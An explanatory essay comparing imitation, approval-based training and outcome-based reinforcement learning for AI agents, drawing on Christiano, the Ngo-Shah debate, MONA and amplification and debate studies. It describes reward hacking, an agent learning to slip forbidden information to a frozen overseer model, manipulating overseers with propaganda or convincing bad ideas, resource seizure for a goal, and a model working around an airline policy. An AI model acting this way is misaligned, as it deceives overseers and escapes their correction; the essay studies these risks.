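# Does training AI by imitation or approval cost more than optimising a goal directly?

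## What are the three ways of training, and what would count as an extra cost?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a search, filling in a form or sending a message. Developers can train one in three ways. In imitation learning, they record what a skilled demonstrator does, and the agent learns to do the same in the same situation. In approval-based training, an overseer (a person, another model, or a team of both) rates the actions the agent proposes, and the agent learns to take the action the overseer would rate highest. In direct goal optimisation, a person or a program measures the result without judging the separate actions, and training reinforces the whole sequence of actions when the result is good. In practice this means reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, which is a score for what the actions achieved, such as passing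 a test or winning a game.

Most large language models are trained in more than one of these ways before release. But many people suspect that imitation and approval cost more than optimising a goal directly, because the agent then learns through someone's judgement rather than directly from the result. How much more they cost depends on what one counts as a cost and what one compares them with.

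### One booking, three training signals

Suppose an agent has to book a trip for a traveller who must be in Lisbon by noon on Monday, can spend 900 euros, and may need to fly home a day early. The agent has to search for flights, ask about baggage, read the fare rules, choose a flight, find a hotel, pay, and write to the traveller with the details. In this example, that takes twenty actions.

*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) already tests agents on work of this kind. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while making changes in a database. The airline tasks include bookings, cancellations, seat upgrades and itinerary changes (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database exactly matches the correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer all the necessary information. The agent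 scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. A developer who trained an agent on that score would be optimising the goal directly. The agent would receive a single number after its twenty actions. People would write down the correct final state beforehand and would not need to watch the agent work.

A score of 0 does not show whether the mistake was in the fare at step six or the date at step fifteen. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result is called credit assignment. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three language models each made fifty attempts at each of 200 customer-service tasks. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. In each of those tasks the runs diverged at some point, perhaps at a choice by the model or a remark from the simulated customer, but the final score does not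 show where. On the remaining tasks all fifty attempts ended the same way, so a learner that compares good runs with bad ones would have had nothing to compare.

Reinforcement learning estimates, directly or indirectly, how much reward tends to follow each action. This quantity, called the action value and usually written Q, is the total reward expected from taking an action in a given situation and acting well from then on.

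$$Q(s_i, a_i) = r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action, $r$ the reward, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose that at step six the agent can choose a flight with a forty-minute connection in Madrid, after which the trip works out 60 per cent of the time, or a direct flight, after which it works out 90 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a good trip and no discount, the action values are 0.6 and 0.9. The agent has to learn these values by trying both flights. After twenty completed trips with each, a gap of 0.3 is a little over two standard errors, so the agent needs around forty trips to tell the two flights apart with fair confidence, even when this is the only one of twenty choices being tested and everything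 else is held fixed.

An overseer who knows Madrid airport can see straight away that forty minutes is too short. In approval-based training the overseer rates the choice at step six itself, before any plane has left. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, put the idea in a formula. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

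where $r^I$ is whatever reward the action earns on the spot and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The long sum of later rewards has gone. The optimisation horizon, meaning the number of future steps of reward that influence the training of the current action, shrinks from the whole trip to a single step. All foresight has to come in through $r^A$. If the overseer could report exact action values, the agent would choose the same flight as a perfect direct optimiser. A real overseer reports a guess.

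A human rating can serve as an outcome reward, as when the traveller gives the finished trip five stars and training then reinforces all twenty actions. Rating each step does not make the training approval-based if training adds up the ratings over the whole trip, because the agent can still gain by taking a poor step now that makes its later ratings higher. In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same step-level rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learner and to a short-sighted one, and changed only how far back the training carried the reward. They also insist that the overseer must rate an action without observing its consequences, since a rating given in hindsight would bring the outcome back into the reward.

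For imitation, the developer might record what an experienced travel agent does at the same screen. Each record pairs a situation with her action, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that action in that situation. All the data the learner will receive exists before training starts. Nobody scores the learner's own attempts, and the records need not show whether her bookings worked out or which flights she considered and rejected. The method is more common than its name suggests. In *How common is imitation?*, Paul Christiano points out that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and that translation and transcription systems copy translators and transcribers. He names reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as exceptions. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and the debate over extra cost developed largely around his proposals.

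An agent that pursues a measured reward may score highly through behaviour the designer did not want, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the reward depended only on price, date and arrival time, an agent that met the budget by falsely declaring the traveller a student would still get full marks. An agent can also hack approval, for instance by wording its proposal to make a bad flight sound good to the overseer, but it has only one step in which to do so.

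Sometimes the measure errs the other way and penalises a result that the customer would welcome. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which a customer with a Basic Economy ticket wanted a different flight. The airline's policy ruled out changes for that fare, and the test counted a refusal as the right answer. But the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation, so Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight under the new cabin's rules. According to Anthropic's model card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, such workarounds lowered the model's score, and more explicit wording in the policy stopped them. This was not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the model lost reward by it. Whether it was good service or rule-bending depends on whether the customer or the airline sets the goal, and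 the test was scored by the airline's policy.

### Four costs under one name

The most visible extra cost of training by approval or imitation is labour, since it can take more labels or more demonstrations. Twenty actions may need twenty ratings, where direct optimisation needs one check at the end. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* describes the objection that training on decisions needs expensive feedback about individual decisions, or demonstrations by experts in the particular field, whereas data about the world and about what people want is already plentiful. But checking outcomes takes labour too. Somebody had to write out the correct final database for every τ-bench task, and Christiano remarks that outside simple, well-defined domains it is already hard to define a reward that produces the desired behaviour. A fair comparison would also count the hours spent repairing rewards.

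Computation during training is a separate cost. In *AI control on cheap*, Christiano pictures an overseer who works with several AI assistants as capable as the agent, spends hours on a decision the agent made in a minute, and asks the assistants hundreds of questions. Evaluating every training action this way would make training enormously more expensive, but he argues that this is avoidable, chiefly because the overseer can rate a small fraction of the actions. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of computation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) notes that a reinforcement learner must gather its data by acting and learns rather little from each attempt, which could make it much more expensive than plain language modelling. Language modelling is itself a form of imitation, because it trains a system to predict text that people wrote,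 so the extra computing cost of imitation could well be negative.

The finished agent may also be slower or more expensive to run. If it has to wait for an overseer before it pays for the hotel, every booking takes longer and the developer has to keep paying the overseer. Christiano's design is meant to avoid this by using the overseer only to provide training data, so the agent acts immediately in normal use and has no extra overhead. The difference matters because the developer pays for training once but pays running costs on every booking.

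Unlike the other costs, a lower ceiling on ability remains however much of the same data is added. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A human overseer would have rated it badly, and more ratings from the same overseer would have been no better. A better-informed overseer might do better. One way to get one is amplification, in which a human works with copies of the AI system so that the team judges or demonstrates better than the human could alone. This raises the ceiling but takes more computation, so part of the cost in ability can become a cost in computation.

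Hubinger's overview gives two terms for deciding whether such costs matter. Training competitiveness means that a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system is good enough for the uses people want. Labels and training computation affect training competitiveness, while operating cost and the ceiling affect performance competitiveness. A method can have one without the other. For example, an agent that learns to copy a travel agent from old records might be quick and cheap to train, but still find no customers if a rival's agent plans better trips.

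The way a cost grows can matter more than its size today. Christiano aims for "modest additive overhead", an extra cost that does not depend on the difficulty of the problem or the capability of the AI. Suppose the ratings for the booking agent cost 50,000 euros and the rest of the training costs a million. The ratings then add 5 per cent. If a later, far more capable agent costs a billion to train and needs the same 50,000 euros' worth of ratings, they add only 0.005 per cent, whereas an overhead that stayed at 5 per cent would come to 50 million euros. Christiano suspects that society could live with aligned AI that is 10 per cent more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive, but he prefers to aim for no overhead because he thinks "minor" inefficiencies tend to prove impractical later.

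Writers on AI safety often use the broader term "alignment tax" for whatever one gives up to make a system do what people want. Markovial and Dakara, two contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, say that with no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes, which is a very wide range.

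### More than what?

"Direct goal optimisation" has two meanings, and a training method can have an extra cost relative to one but not the other. It can mean an ideal agent that pursues what we really want. Christiano uses this baseline when he compares his approval-directed agent with an algorithm that "actually cares" about doing what we want. It can also mean a learner that could be built today and trained on a measurable stand-in, such as money earned or presses of a reward button. Christiano uses this second baseline in the same essay when he discusses the cost of training.

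Invented figures make the difference plain. Imagine that three agents each book a hundred trips.

| Agent | Trips that pass the automatic check | Trips that satisfy the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent that pursues what the traveller wants | 92 | 95 |
| Agent trained on the automatic check | 97 | 80 |
| Approval-trained agent | 90 | 85 |

The agent trained by approval satisfies ten fewer travellers than the ideal agent, but compared with the agent that somebody could actually build, it passes the automatic check seven fewer times and satisfies five more travellers. Whether approval does worse therefore depends on the comparison and the measure. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained by their method will "almost by definition" achieve less reward than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is to be expected, because the ordinary learner optimises total reward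 and theirs does not. But the reward here is the automatic check, so their remark doesn't settle which agent satisfies more travellers.

The two baselines converge when the measured score captures the goal completely. In Go, for example, the rules define winning, and winning is all anyone wants. Training on outcomes is then an attempt to build the ideal agent, and any shortfall from training by approval or imitation is a real loss. The less completely the score captures the goal, the more likely it is that a lost point of measured reward was one nobody needed. In travel, the score captures the goal somewhat less completely than in Go, as the Basic Economy customer found.

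### Where the doubt came from

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals, with the aim of making AI safer. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, he explains that judging a whole possible future would require far more wisdom than anyone now has, whereas judging an action well enough requires knowing only what the AI system knows. Others soon questioned the efficiency of such agents. Christiano reports that several commenters doubted his methods could work with only a small additive overhead, and that many researchers objected, from practical experience, that learning goals seems easier and more powerful than learning good behaviour directly.

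The intuition that training by imitation or approval costs more rests on the idea that it is often easy to check a result but hard to know how to achieve it. On this view, anyone who demonstrates or rates the steps must already know how to achieve the result, so the developer pays for that person's time at every step and ends up with an agent that knows no more than that person did. An agent rewarded for the result doesn't need this guidance and may find a method that nobody knew.

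Imitation and approval need separate answers because they require different things. Approval requires someone who can recognise a good action, while imitation requires someone who can perform it and an agent that can perform it in the same way. Plenty of travellers could tell a good itinerary from a bad one but couldn't plan one themselves. An approval-trained agent can therefore earn a high rating for a route through Porto that its overseer would never have thought of, whereas an imitator gets no credit for that route if the demonstrator always flew through Madrid. However, the imitator may be able to learn from existing records without any new ratings. Christiano has granted that an imitator is at a disadvantage by default, but sees no reason why an approval-directed agent should be at a serious one.

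## Is an approval-trained agent limited by what its overseer can foresee?

When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, he conceded that their ability is limited. Such an agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. In his chess example, an approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could have found better ones, whereas an optimal agent plays the moves that are actually good. Christiano called this a serious problem, but one that developers could fix by trial and error, because the agent would merely underperform.

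An agent can also fail to use some of what its overseer knows, depending on how she rates actions. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1 per cent and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If she always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If she would instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to the detour and −100 to a collapse, the expected rating for crossing drops to −0.01, and the agent takes the detour. She therefore has to convey how much better one action is than another, which comes close to estimating the action value Q.

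### The work that passes to the overseer

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that this limit makes approval training more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which of its actions led there. An overseer who rates each action before seeing its results has to work that out herself, and has to anticipate every mechanism she wants the agent to learn to use. Ngo concluded that she needs to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a significant margin.

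His example is an agent that sends an email. Under approval-based training, the overseer must decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give the email a reward of 0 and wait. When a reply makes the email's worth clearer, she rewards the agent, and the learning algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email without her having to look at it again. Ngo makes the same point about a speech, which is easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and about a startup idea, which is easier to judge after somebody has tried it.

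AlphaGo's Move 37 is the standard example of an action whose value nobody could see at the time. Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo had learned first from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, for which the developers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. Ngo argues that AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before they could train for it.

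Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That rarity matters more for imitation than for approval, and people do sometimes play moves that rare. Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match, was given the same odds. Move 37 is out of an approval-trained agent's reach because experts misjudged it even after seeing it on the board.

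### Turning approval into reward and back

Ngo also showed that approval and reward are formally interchangeable. In a task where each action leads to a known next state, the action value under the best play obeys

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Now let $M(s,a)$ be any approval rating whatever. Putting $M$ in the place of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

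$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An agent that maximises this reward over the whole task will choose the same actions as one that takes the highest-rated action at each step.

For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might have two possible actions. The first earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 10, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second earns 5 and ends the task, so its value is 5. An agent that looked only at immediate reward would choose the second. An overseer who rates the actions 9 and 5 leads the agent to choose the first, better action in a single step. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each rating recovers the original rewards, which are 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the first action and 5 for the second, which has no next state.

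Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that with exact ratings of this kind, an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves optimally over the whole task. The limit on the agent's performance therefore comes from errors in the ratings, not from looking only one step ahead.

Those errors need not limit the agent to the overseer's own performance. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an overseer who plays suboptimally but correctly predicts how well she would do from each position. An agent that maximises her approval does at least as well as she does, and usually better if she sometimes chooses badly. For example, a travel agent might always book the Madrid connection out of habit, even though she knows that her trips go right more often when the traveller is already booked on a direct flight. An imitator would copy the habit, while an approval-trained agent would book the direct flight.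 The proof assumes exact predictions and perfect training, and it guarantees only the improvement from choosing better one step at a time.

Suppose the overseer in the numerical example thinks the next state is worth 5 when it is really worth 10. She rates the first action at 4.5, so the agent takes the rival action, worth 5. Mechanically converting her ratings into rewards does not fix this. If she recognises the next state's true worth once the agent is there and rates the best action in it at 10, the formula gives the first action a reward of 4.5 − 9 = −4.5. This penalty offsets the next state's higher value, leaving the first action's total value at 4.5. Ngo's remedy is for the overseer to notice her mistake and add a reward to correct it. An extra 5 on arrival, discounted to 4.5, raises the first action's value to 9. This works only if training carries reward back to earlier actions,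 which approval-based training is designed not to do.

The conversion has its own limits. The formula requires finding the highest rating in the next state, which is much harder when an agent can write any email than when it chooses among a few buttons. It also assumes that the agent cannot influence the training process. One commenter on Ngo's essay objected that the conversion proves too much, because it works for any ratings, including random numbers. To know whether approval leads to dangerous or useful behaviour, we have to look at how actual overseers choose their ratings.

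### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the study by Farquhar and colleagues, replied to Ngo in the comments, defending approval on the grounds that people cannot specify rewards correctly. He agreed that if they could, making them give approval instead would be a significant handicap, because they would have to work out the consequences of plans that the agent could have explored for itself.

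Shah responded to the charge of shifting work onto the overseer by arguing that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway. Nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action, and he did not want to leave the prediction to an agent that might not choose by human standards. Ngo had already accepted that plans lasting years or decades require predicted feedback. But he expected many consequences to show within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to backtrack. He also expected most training to happen in simulation, where developers can easily run a task to the end, and he thought they could later reward a deployed agent for actions it took a week or a month before. Shah's point therefore applies to a plan to reform a country's pension system but not to the email. The approval-trained agent's handicap is greatest where results come quickly and are easy to score, as with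 code that has to pass a set of tests.

Shah also argued that approval saves the agent work, because the overseer has already solved the credit assignment problem. In the example above, the agent can read the 9 off the rating. If somebody converts the rating into a reward of 0 now and more later, the agent has to rediscover the 9 by trial. Fitting a fixed rating is ordinary supervised learning, whereas Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, fits a target that shifts as the agent's own estimates change. Ngo agreed that after a purely mechanical conversion, training on approval would work better than training on the reward. He added that he would consider approval more competitive if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning. But the agent avoids this work only because the overseer has already arrived at the 9, so her effort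 should be counted too.

Shah was most concerned with the effect of mistakes. He argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best way to score, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He cited a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating the boat's actions would not have approved of the circling.

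Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. A simple reward for berries gives the agent a reason to seize land and resources, since those help it get more berries. But an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries will approve of seizing land and resources too. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo answered that she could penalise this just as well through a reward, if she was equally able to notice it. He said that most approval functions may well be harmless, but that this is no advantage if none of the harmless ones describes a competent agent.

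Whether she would notice equally well is an empirical question, and the boat race suggests one reason she might not. The score's designers wrote it before they had seen any circling, while someone who approves actions has to look at each one. Ngo granted that approval could force overseers to pay attention, but he doubted that anyone would give up so much for that benefit.

### What happens if the overseer waits

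One way to reduce the overseer's burden is to let her see the results before she rates. She watches the whole task, then goes back and approves or disapproves of each action. Ngo calls this semi-myopia, because training still optimises only one step ahead while the ratings draw on what actually happened. In the email example, she reads the reply before rating the email. Shah had always imagined approval working this way, with the overseer having the same information she would have when giving rewards.

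Ngo agreed that this removes part of the handicap, but it also brings back manipulation. Suppose a series of actions persuades the overseer that the final state is wonderful when it is not. Looking back, she approves of every action in the series, and training reinforces them all, just as if she had given the last one a huge reward. The overseer now assigns credit across time instead of the agent, and she makes the same mistake. As a precaution, Shah suggested that she rate actions before the agent has had enough steps to manipulate her.

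Farquhar and colleagues later saw the problem return in an experiment. They calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its result, and the agent learned to slip forbidden information to the frozen model. The experiment had no human overseer to fool, so it bears more on outcome-based approval in general than on Ngo's persuaded overseer. They describe a range of designs. At the cautious end, an overseer approves only of actions that would help her finish the task herself. At the other end, she carries out the task in the real world and calculates her approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall as designs move away from the cautious end.

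Ngo argued that even an overseer who never sees the results can be manipulated if she predicts them well enough. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, and it may sway her. If she predicts it only roughly, she may be safe, but she cannot train the agent for tasks in which details matter. An overseer of rocket building, for example, would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo did not rule out predictions that are detailed enough for rockets but too coarse to convey propaganda, but he thought them unlikely. His case is weaker for a small team with ordinary foresight, which would be safe from the propaganda because it can reject a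 plan it doesn't follow, although its agent would not build the rocket.

### When judging is easier than producing

An overseer's limited foresight would matter less if overseers could recognise good actions that they would never have thought of. There is reason to expect this in some cases, because an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anybody who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The advantage of judging an answer over producing it is therefore the work saved by not having to search.

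This is why Go is an awkward case for approval. A player never has more than 361 points on which to place a stone. An overseer who could rate every move accurately could rate them all and play the best one, so judging a move well is nearly as hard as choosing it. A finished game is easy to judge, and outcome reward relies on that. Planning a trip is different because flights, hotels and dates combine in far more ways than anyone could check, so many travellers can recognise a good itinerary without being able to plan one.

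Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check another answer by comparing the two. When there are many right answers, a producer needs only one and can choose a safe one, whereas a judge must also decide borderline cases. For example, most people can name a hotel they would happily stay in faster than they can decide whether an unfamiliar one with mixed reviews will do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that studies usually find checking easier than producing, but cites one case in which language models were better at writing "oracles", which are tests of whether a program behaves correctly, than at telling which oracles were right.

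Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. A computational gap comes from the difficulty of search, as in factoring. An aesthetic gap lets people recognise great prose without being able to write it. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. To study the factual kind, they taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. At each stage, they asked the models either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The models could judge answers before they could supply them. With more training the gap usually closed, though one small model kept it to the end. A judge's factual advantage therefore seems largest where knowledge is limited, and it can disappear as the producer learns.

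In the same experiments, models trained on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. An overseer model that learned an airline's new baggage rule this way might approve of bookings made under either rule.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems, step by step. With few exceptions, a model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right when solving the problems. This shows that the models did better than approving every step unread, which would have made the two shares equal. That is a modest standard, and on problems where most steps were wrong, a model could also have met it by rejecting every step.

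*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results on when judging works. In the study, fifteen models judged one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, and caught weak models' mistakes more easily than strong models'. Better problem-solvers generally made better judges, but mainly on problems of medium difficulty. When strong models had written the answers, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more as a judge than a much smaller model.

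In other cases, selection by a good judge made up for much of a producer's weakness. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Google Gemma models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the difference in their performance shrank by about three quarters. But the ceiling argument is about a weak overseer and a strong agent, and Zhou and colleagues found mistakes hardest to catch when the producer was strong. The models they tested are now well behind the best, and the studies' tasks differ too much to give a single figure for the gap.

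In all these experiments, an answer was already right or wrong when the judge saw it. Even a step in a proof is valid or invalid as soon as somebody writes it down. The worth of an email, however, depends on a reply that nobody has written yet. An overseer may be excellent at spotting a wrong fare but no better than anyone else at predicting whether a guesthouse owner will answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally that the gap between judging and producing is even wider for creative work, because originality makes the search harder. But the judge of creative work has only a rough sense of quality, so choosing the pieces she rates highest improves the average but doesn't guarantee that any particular piece is good.

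### Making the overseer stronger than the agent

The other way to raise the limit is amplification. Ngo had challenged defenders of approval to explain how anyone could train an agent to play Go at a superhuman level without looking at outcomes. Shah's answer was to amplify the overseer so that it stayed more powerful than the agent, even as the agent became stronger than any human. The overseer would be too slow for everyday use, so developers would still want the faster agent. The agent could surprise people with new strategies, but only ones the overseer could also have come up with.

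Hubinger compares two versions of amplification. In both, a human answers questions with the help of the current model. In imitative amplification, developers train the model to give the answers that this team gives, then repeat the process with the improved model. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would approach a tree of humans consulting humans, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each person passed five sub-questions down to others, a tree with ten levels of helpers would need about twelve million people, so it makes sense to use a model instead. In approval-based amplification, developers train the model to give answers that the team rates highly, even if the team would not have given those answers itself.

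Hubinger thought training by imitative amplification would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. That would be enough if most of the economic value of advanced AI lies in cognitive work. The model would also have to pass a check for deceptive or dangerous behaviour, which could be hard. The finished system's performance depends on what a tree of humans can do. It should be able to compete if people can always break a hard task down into easier ones, but it will fall short if the hardest tasks need sudden insights that no division of labour can reproduce.

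Hubinger was less certain about the approval-based version. He expected human approval to provide a richer training signal, and so make training more efficient, because evaluating behaviour is generally easier than producing it. But he allowed that a strong language model measuring the distance between two answers might provide an equally rich signal. A commenter objected that a score contains much less information than a complete demonstration. Hubinger replied that evaluation can still provide a richer signal, as in reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because a demonstration contains more bits but describes the demonstrator's behaviour, while a score evaluates the agent's own.

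Hubinger thought the finished system could be better or worse than the tree of humans. A model trained for approval might contribute ideas that no human would have had. It might also learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. Developers will notice the problem if the faults in those ideas show up quickly, but if they take years to appear, the method will look more competitive than it is. These are one researcher's judgements from 2020, based on argument, not experiments.

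Ngo was not persuaded by either version. He considered amplification an important line of research, but saw no reason why a strengthened overseer should give approval rather than rewards. Hubinger pointed out that the story of the propaganda novel does not apply to the imitative version, because the overseer only produces her own best answer and never evaluates the model's actions. Ngo accepted this as reasonable but did not expect imitative amplification to keep up with other methods. Abram Demski, another participant, noted that independent mistakes on separate questions do little harm, but a wrong conclusion that passes up through the tree can spoil many answers at once.

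Recent experiments have tested a simpler kind of help, in which a second model criticises an answer before the overseer judges it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles and argued for its answers to a weaker judge. In some runs, a critic said whether it agreed before the judge decided. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge tended to accept its view without checking it. A single critique helped almost as much as a longer debate.

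Both conditions are relevant to amplification. An agent that has surpassed its human overseer can supply a critic better than she is, so she should have help when she needs it, provided she keeps checking what the critic tells her. However, there were only five pairings, and all the tasks had answers that a program could verify.

Human judges seem able to use such help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they followed a debate. On related topics it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the smaller rise is not evidence that the benefit carries over. The results for weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvement to decline.

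Amplification can help an overseer judge more of what an agent does, but it is less clear that this help can keep pace with the agent. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels and others that measured oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

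### Can an overseer rate actions without forecasting their consequences?

By the end of their exchange, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they were divided over whether people can give approval other than by estimating how good an action's consequences will be. Ngo argued that if they cannot, the overseer is mentally calculating an outcome reward and converting it into an action value, and she would do better to look at the outcome than to predict it. In that case, approval is at a disadvantage whenever the outcome can be observed.

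Shah thought that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they meet something new. Most people reject killing one person to save five with his organs, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by adding up the results. An overseer could rate many actions in the same way. For example, she could disapprove of a booking agent falsely declaring the traveller a student without predicting what would follow. Ngo, however, thought people naturally think in terms of outcomes. He accepted that an overseer might reward good steps of reasoning without working out where they lead, but expected this to be very hard for a task like Go.

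Rules of thumb are easy to apply, but many of them are based on consequences that people observed in the past. A travel agent who rejects every forty-minute connection in Madrid may not be predicting anything about this particular flight, but her rule exists because earlier travellers missed theirs. Such a rule works as long as the new case resembles the old ones. The professionals who thought Move 37 was a mistake had learned rules like this, developed over centuries. Shah conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences, but his hopes depended on an overseer more intelligent than the agent. Ngo replied that he had been considering that case too, and that the answer would depend on what actually happens inside amplification.

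## Can the price of careful feedback be kept small?

Relying on an overseer who judges well may still be impractical if every rating takes her hours of work with AI assistants. In *AI control on cheap*, Christiano argues that the overseer needs to rate only a small fraction of the agent's actions, and only during training. His general claim is that aligned systems could be very efficient, and he uses approval-directed agents as a concrete example without particularly meaning to advocate them.

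The overseer can be very slow, since the finished agent acts without her. Christiano concludes that any reasonably effective method of alignment, however inefficient, could supply training data. For example, if a system does what people want but is only 10 per cent as efficient as its unaligned rivals, developers could use it as an overseer and train a fast agent on its ratings. This leaves open whether the ratings lead to the right behaviour and how many of them training needs.

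### When maximising approval amounts to maximising value

Let $A(a)$ be the overseer's rating of an action $a$, and let $V(a)$ be how good the action really is, counting its full effect on what people value. The agent knows neither number for certain. It has some evidence $E$ and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's condition is that

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a)\mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a)\mid E]$$

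for every action and any evidence. If it holds, the action with the highest expected rating also has the highest expected value, and the agent loses nothing by training on $A$.

The overseer does not have to be right every time. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence gives the left box a 70 per cent chance. An overseer with the same evidence rates the boxes 0.7 and 0.3. An overseer who has looked inside rates the box with the diamond 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know what she saw, so the ratings it expects are still 0.7 and 0.3. The agent takes the left box in both cases, which is the best choice given its evidence.

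Now suppose the agent has noticed a scratch that makes the right box the better bet, but the overseer has missed it. The agent can predict that she will prefer the left box, so it takes that one. Her mistakes do harm when the agent can predict them. The same is true if the agent has learned which wordings impress her, because it knows that $A$ will exceed $V$ when it uses them. Christiano proposes giving the overseer far more time and help than the agent had. He thinks it "quite plausible" that she would then catch everything the agent can work out about $V$, though he grants that this isn't obvious.

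### Consulting the overseer on one trial in a hundred

Christiano points out that an approval-trained agent can still use any other data a developer would have used, such as old bookings and fare rules. The ratings need to supply only what people's preferences add to the task. An automatic reward $R$ that is easy to compute, such as the check on the final database, can also provide much of the training signal.

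In his simplest scheme the agent receives $R$ on every trial. On a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of trials the developer also consults the overseer and adds $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then

$$R + \varepsilon\cdot\frac{A-R}{\varepsilon} = A,$$

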